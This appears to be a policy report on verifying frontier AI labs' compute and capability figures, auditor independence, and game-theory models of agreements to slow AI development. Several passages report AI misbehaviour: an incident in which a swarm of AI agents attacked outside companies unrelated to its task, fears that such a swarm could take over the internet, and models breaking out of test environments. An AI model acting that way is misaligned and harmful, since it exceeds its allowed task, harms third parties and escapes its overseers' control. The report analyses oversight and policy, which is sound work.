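Computing power leaves evidence outside the company's files, such as chip deliveries and electricity use. For example, a fictional company called Larkmoor plans to train its next model on 100,000 chips. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, uses 1.5 kilowatts, the run should draw about 150 megawatts. If an inspector found the site drawing 300 megawatts, they would want to know what else was running there.

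The inspector would still need access to job records to tell training from serving customers, and could miss chips rented elsewhere. More importantly, electricity use does not reveal improvements in methods. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, so a check on computing power alone could have missed it. Physical checks are much more useful for enforcing a limit on computing power than for confirming a capability score.

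### Who pays and chooses the checker

The White House Accord commits six companies to hiring outside auditors or evaluators, but it doesn't specify who is qualified. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both meet the commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its safety controls to review them, or agree on a scope narrow enough to exclude the biggest risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and could gain from these rules, but the accord does have the gap Desai describes.

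The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could fill part of this gap by accrediting auditors. Meanwhile, Anthropic has published its own criteria, which call for evaluators who have expertise in frontier models, hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and decides who meets them.

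Even an unpaid evaluator may be too close to the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its office is in a research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. It refuses cash from the laboratories but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, far fewer than Anthropic, which can end METR's access at any time.

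METR's later publications are the best evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. Since Gyges wrote in mid-September, METR has called Anthropic's evidence on misalignment far from adequate and questioned how the company publicly described its own speed. METR's assessment of that speed also suggests that a small team can answer one well-defined question. It gives less reason to think a small team could provide continuous oversight, because Anthropic's agents make more than a billion decisions a month.

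The objection about power is harder to answer. Anthropic invited METR, could refuse its requests, and decided which evidence the public would see. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks, but Gyges points out that a bank cannot opt out of legally required oversight.

Public funding could remove a company's control over the people who check its figures. IFP's proposal to put government staff inside the laboratories would do this if the law also guaranteed their access. Alternatively, companies could pay into a common fund and an outside body could assign the auditors, so that no company could reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. Either arrangement would still need people who understand frontier training, many of whom have worked at the laboratories or have friends there.

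## Could shared figures help laboratories agree to slow down?

Verified figures would help most if laboratories are racing mainly because each expects the others to race. They would do little to persuade a company to slow down if it would rather be ahead on its own than slow down with everyone else. People who want a slowdown usually describe laboratories as being in the first situation, while their critics suspect the second.

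### The proposals of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July employees' letter, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to set the pace of the whole frontier. It asks the US government to help create the option of slowing down, which is less than asking for a slowdown. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki, Kaplan and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

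John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that laboratories may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. This matters because a research director who privately wants to slow down will probably keep racing if they think nobody else agrees. Schulman also wants laboratories to start designing mechanisms before the government gets involved.

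In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and wrote that companies must slow down. The first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the July incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked outside companies unrelated to its task. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

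The plan has three steps:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic took the first step alone, and Amodei calls it the key to verifying any promise about pacing. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

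The endorsements did not specify a speed, and supporters of pacing want very different ones. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the policy writer Dean Ball, who signed the July letter, describes a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Shared figures would let people state this disagreement in numbers, though they can't settle it.

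*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from building its successors without people, and pacing. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait and has delayed a pretraining run by six weeks.

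In Lifland's median forecast, the 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, if the company kept it up throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week delay to pretraining would delay automation by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the pretraining delay's effect. All these estimates are very uncertain.

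A waiting period would suit a reporting scheme well. An evaluator would need the date the company finished the model, the model's capability score, and the date staff or agents first used it for capabilities research. The last requires access to internal records, but none requires judging whether the model is safe.

### From figures to an agreement

A company that has seen its rivals' figures still has several steps to go before it slows down. The companies first need a shared understanding of where each of them stands, and information helps most with this step. Suppose the fictional Larkmoor has an internal model that scores 181 on the capability index and believes its main rival has reached 188. If scores rise by 14 points a year, Larkmoor would think it was six months behind. If the rival's real score is 180, Larkmoor is slightly ahead and has been rushing for no reason. A third party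 could correct the mistake even by giving the rival's score only as a five-point range.

#### Choosing a trigger

The companies then have to agree on what would make them slow down. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means, and distinguishes three kinds of it. Input limits restrict the resources, such as computing power, that go into improving AI. Safety gates require a company to meet a safety standard before it continues development. Speed limits cap the amount of progress in a given period. Leicht would combine all three in sequence.

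Input limits and safety gates need different figures. An input limit requires companies to report how they divide their computing power. A safety gate requires somebody to judge evidence about safety as well as capability. OpenAI's proposed common limits are safety gates, since companies could exceed them once they had reached a milestone in monitoring.

Enforcing a speed limit requires capability scores over time, and measurement error makes enforcement slow. Suppose companies may gain seven index points a year, half the recent pace. After one quarter, a company that obeys the limit will gain about 1.75 points, while one that continues at the recent pace will gain about 3.5. With the same measurement error as in the five-point trigger example, one quarter's scores can't distinguish the two companies. After a year they are seven points apart, which the scores would usually show, but by then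 the company that broke the limit has had a year's head start.

People disagree about which of these designs is better. Leicht thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure, but that they are also fairly easy to game. Lifland prefers capping the computing power used for AI research over blocking models above a capability threshold until safety catches up. Better figures would help with either design but would not show which one is right.

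#### Making the promise conditional

A company that slows down unconditionally may achieve less than it hopes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing laboratories and finds that when one adopts the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow down only part of the way. A promise to slow down if the others do gives them more reason to follow, but the company must be able to observe whether they have. Without shared figures, it could not tell whether its rivals had met the condition in an offer such as "we will stop at 190 if you do."

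Laboratories have matched each other's commitments in one small case. After Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, Altman called it a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, and the companies' legal risk is greatest when they promise each other to hold back better models.

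#### Responding to a breach

Information can reveal that a company has broken its promise, provided that evaluators can see internal models and not just a report, but information alone cannot make the company stop. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that the White House Accord sets no penalties and does not address how fast companies develop AI.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) shares Gyges's objection that embedded evaluators, unlike bank supervisors, have no government force behind them. Karpf expects the evaluators either to end up working for the companies or to be outmatched by them, and compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but points out that every part of the plan also benefits Anthropic.

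The heads of the leading laboratories disagree about how much power the government should have. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted independent testing and a single standards body led by the United States. Amodei also wanted a federal agency that could block a release. Without such an agency, if one company broke an agreement to slow down, the main response would be for the others to start racing again. That threat may deter cheating, but carrying it out would end the slowdown.

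### A game between two companies

A simple game shows when shared figures can change a decision. Larkmoor and one rival each choose to slow down or race. The payoffs are illustrative and measure how good each outcome is for a company, including its share of the danger. Larkmoor's payoff is listed first.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkmoor slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Larkmoor races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

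Both companies do best if both slow down, but a company that slows down alone gets nothing. Let p be the probability, in Larkmoor's view, that the rival slows. Slowing is worth 4p to Larkmoor on average. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is therefore better only if

4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3

If Larkmoor thinks the chances are even, it races, although it would prefer both to slow down. The rival can reason the same way, and then both race because neither trusts the other.

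Now suppose that Larkmoor receives a report on the rival before it decides. An evaluator has checked the figures. If the rival is complying, the report is favourable 90% of the time, and if it isn't, 20% of the time. Starting from even odds, Larkmoor's belief after a favourable report is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

This is well above two-thirds, so Larkmoor slows down. An unchecked report is much less useful, because a rival that is secretly racing will usually send a favourable one too. If a complying rival sends a favourable report 95% of the time and a racing rival does so 80% of the time, the same calculation gives only 54%, and Larkmoor still races.

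The checked report would persuade a company that initially put the chance of its rival slowing at 31% or more, while the unchecked report would persuade it only if its initial estimate was at least 63%. Sending the unchecked report every quarter wouldn't help much, because a company that lied in one report would probably lie in the next.

Even a good check causes false alarms. A rival that keeps its promise still has a one-in-ten chance of an unfavourable report each time. Over four quarterly reports, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, if the errors are independent. An agreement that ended after one bad report would often collapse even though the rival had kept its promise, so the companies should have the evaluator repeat the test before ending it.

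The rival also needs a report on Larkmoor. If only Larkmoor receives one, the rival may still expect Larkmoor to race, and may then change its own mind about slowing down. Common knowledge matters for the same reason, because each company has to know that the other has been reassured.

#### If winning alone is worth more

The result changes if racing alone is worth 5. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, and slowing is still worth 4p. Slowing would be better only if p were greater than 2, which is impossible. Even if Larkmoor were certain its rival would slow, it would race and get 5 instead of 4, so no report about the rival can help. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

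Much of the debate about racing is over which game-theory model fits the laboratories or countries involved. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the argument that racing is justified because the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing increases several risks, that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If these arguments are right, racing alone has fewer benefits than it seems to, and shared figures could help laboratories agree to slow down.

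They are less convincing for a company than for a country. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of an AI race, the danger falls on the developer that cuts corners, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. With frontier AI, most of the people a disaster would hurt don't work for any laboratory, while the winner keeps the profits. A company could easily value racing alone at 5 even if the public would give it a negative value.

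Other shared information could still change a company's payoffs, and evidence about danger is more useful for this than a capability score. For example, if the companies told one another how often their models had broken out of test environments, a company that had valued winning at 5 might lower that to 3.

A penalty would also change the payoffs. Suppose evaluators catch a company that races 80% of the time, and it then pays a fine worth 2.5. The expected fine is 2, which lowers the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 3 and for racing together from 2 to 0. Slowing is then at least as good as racing, whatever the rival does. Checked figures help by raising the chance that a company that races is caught.

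#### How quickly a breach comes to light

Companies also make this choice repeatedly, so the threat of a return to racing can deter cheating. Suppose the payoffs are monthly, racing alone yields 5, and Larkmoor values each month at 70% of the one before. If both companies keep slowing down, Larkmoor gets 4 a month, which is worth 4/0.3, or about 13.3. If Larkmoor cheats and the rival finds out after three months, Larkmoor gets 5 for three months and 2 from then on, which is worth about 13.2, so it barely prefers to keep its promise. If the rival takes four months to find out, cheating is worth about 14.3 and Larkmoor breaks the promise.

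Discounting by 30% a month, which would be absurd in most industries, makes some sense if a few months' lead could decide the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a fuller model, in which rivals can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay lets a company build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking the agreement more attractive. This is probably the strongest argument for giving a third party figures about internal models without delay.

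### When knowing more makes a race worse

The best-known model of an AI race suggests that sharing figures could instead make the race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is one minus the winner's safety level. In this model, the danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It also grows as teams learn more about their own capabilities and one another's.

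A simple case shows how this can happen. Two teams have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each cares only about winning without a disaster. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, each does best to set its safety level at 0.5. If both capabilities are public, the team that is behind drops its safety to zero to try to catch up, and the leader sets its safety equal to its lead, the highest level at which it can still win. Two random draws are on average a third apart, so the winner's average safety falls to a third, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%.

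But real laboratories know their own capabilities, so the comparison exaggerates the harm of sharing. If each team in this example knows only its own capability, it does best to set its safety at half that level. The winner's capability averages two-thirds, so its safety again averages one-third. Making both capabilities public therefore leaves the average danger unchanged, though it makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer.

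*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found the same two effects in a model of states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners on safety to win when they learn they are close. Overall, public information is less risky than private information unless the race is very decisive, meaning a small lead makes victory much more likely.

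The best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic are three points apart, which is less than three months of progress at the recent pace, so the two companies may well be in the close case. If automating AI research lets a small lead grow quickly, the race is also decisive. Publishing exact scores without an agreement to slow down could therefore make matters worse.

But the models assume that each side chooses its level of safety alone. If the companies have an agreement, the same figures can also show whether each is keeping to it. A third party that told the companies only who was below the agreed limit would reveal much less about who was ahead.

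#### Laggards

Falling behind seems to make people take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development in a race, where the unsafe option was faster. The researchers varied the maximum risk to participants across three groups to see whether people responded to the danger, their own attitude to risk or their position in the race. As the title indicates, position affected their choices. A game with volunteers is weak evidence about companies with boards and lawyers, but a scheme that showed a company every quarter that it was last could provoke the same reaction.

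A laggard's behavior may also depend on how hostile the competitors are. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, waits to use a risky technology until it has caught up. A more capable laggard in a very hostile race may take the risk sooner.

A leader could offer the laggard something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Neither side needs an outside enforcer, because both are better off keeping the deal. When the rewards for being first are high, the pact works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. In AI, a leading laboratory might share safety methods with a company that agrees to stay below a limit,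 or give it cheap access to its models. The two would need comparable scores to know whether the gap was in the right range.

#### Companies that do not sign

Each company outside an agreement gives the members a reason to leave it. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each laboratory has a stronger incentive to go faster when more laboratories are racing. Removing the contest between them eliminates over 90% of the difference in the probability of catastrophe between racing and coordination. That figure depends on the assumption that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research.

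In the same model, open-source research slows laboratories to the coordinated pace, because nobody gains a private lead from discoveries that everyone receives. Real releases do not have this effect because they come late, laboratories hold back some of their work, and foreign rivals read what they publish.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the problem of the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes were presumably never close to the frontier, so an agreement wouldn't have to include all 72, but its members would need to know if an outsider was catching up.

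Outsiders won't file reports, so the members would have to judge outsiders by their public models, which may be months behind their internal ones. The members could agree in advance that their limit lapses if an outsider's public model comes within, say, five points of it. That would reassure a company that fears being overtaken, but it would also let one reckless competitor end the slowdown.

### China

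Amodei accepts that the American lead over China limits how far democratic countries can slow down by themselves. If they slow by more than that lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. An agreement among American companies would therefore need an estimate of the lead. No existing proposal would supply Chinese laboratories' internal scores, so the estimate would have to come from public models and whatever intelligence agencies know.

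Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and worse algorithms and models to steal. This is plausible for companies that follow closely behind, but less reassuring about original research in China.

Leicht doubts that the China argument will stop American politicians, because America's lead is large enough, and AI volatile enough, that both Congress and the executive branch could soon act without a deal. If nobody has prepared a better method by then, Leicht expects them to use blunt methods, such as shutting down a laboratory or two or banning the deployment of new models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable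 precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

That may be enough for a delay of months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more pessimistic about international restraint than about domestic regulation, but argues that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

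Chinese officials have criticized Amodei's plan. The September essay also urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

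Export controls make data sharing harder. A Chinese laboratory that reported its scores and computing power would show its rivals how well the controls were working and where to tighten them. It would need strong assurances about how its rivals could use the figures.

ABC News reports that Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as helping to make biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. Satellites could count missile silos but can't measure an AI model's capabilities, so a speed limit with China would need either inspectors inside laboratories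 or a limit on something physical, such as computing power.

#### The incident channels

In September 2026 the White House announced an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei applauds in a footnote to the November essay. The hotline would be useful if an AI system escaped or attacked something and one government needed to tell the other that it wasn't deliberate. It gives neither government a reason to report a large jump in an internal model's score, because that isn't an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to a regular dialogue on AI, where they could in principle discuss capability progress.

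The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, has a similar gap. The signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promise to share alerts about serious incidents, but the alerts would not include capability scores or the pace of research. They also promise to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they set no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.
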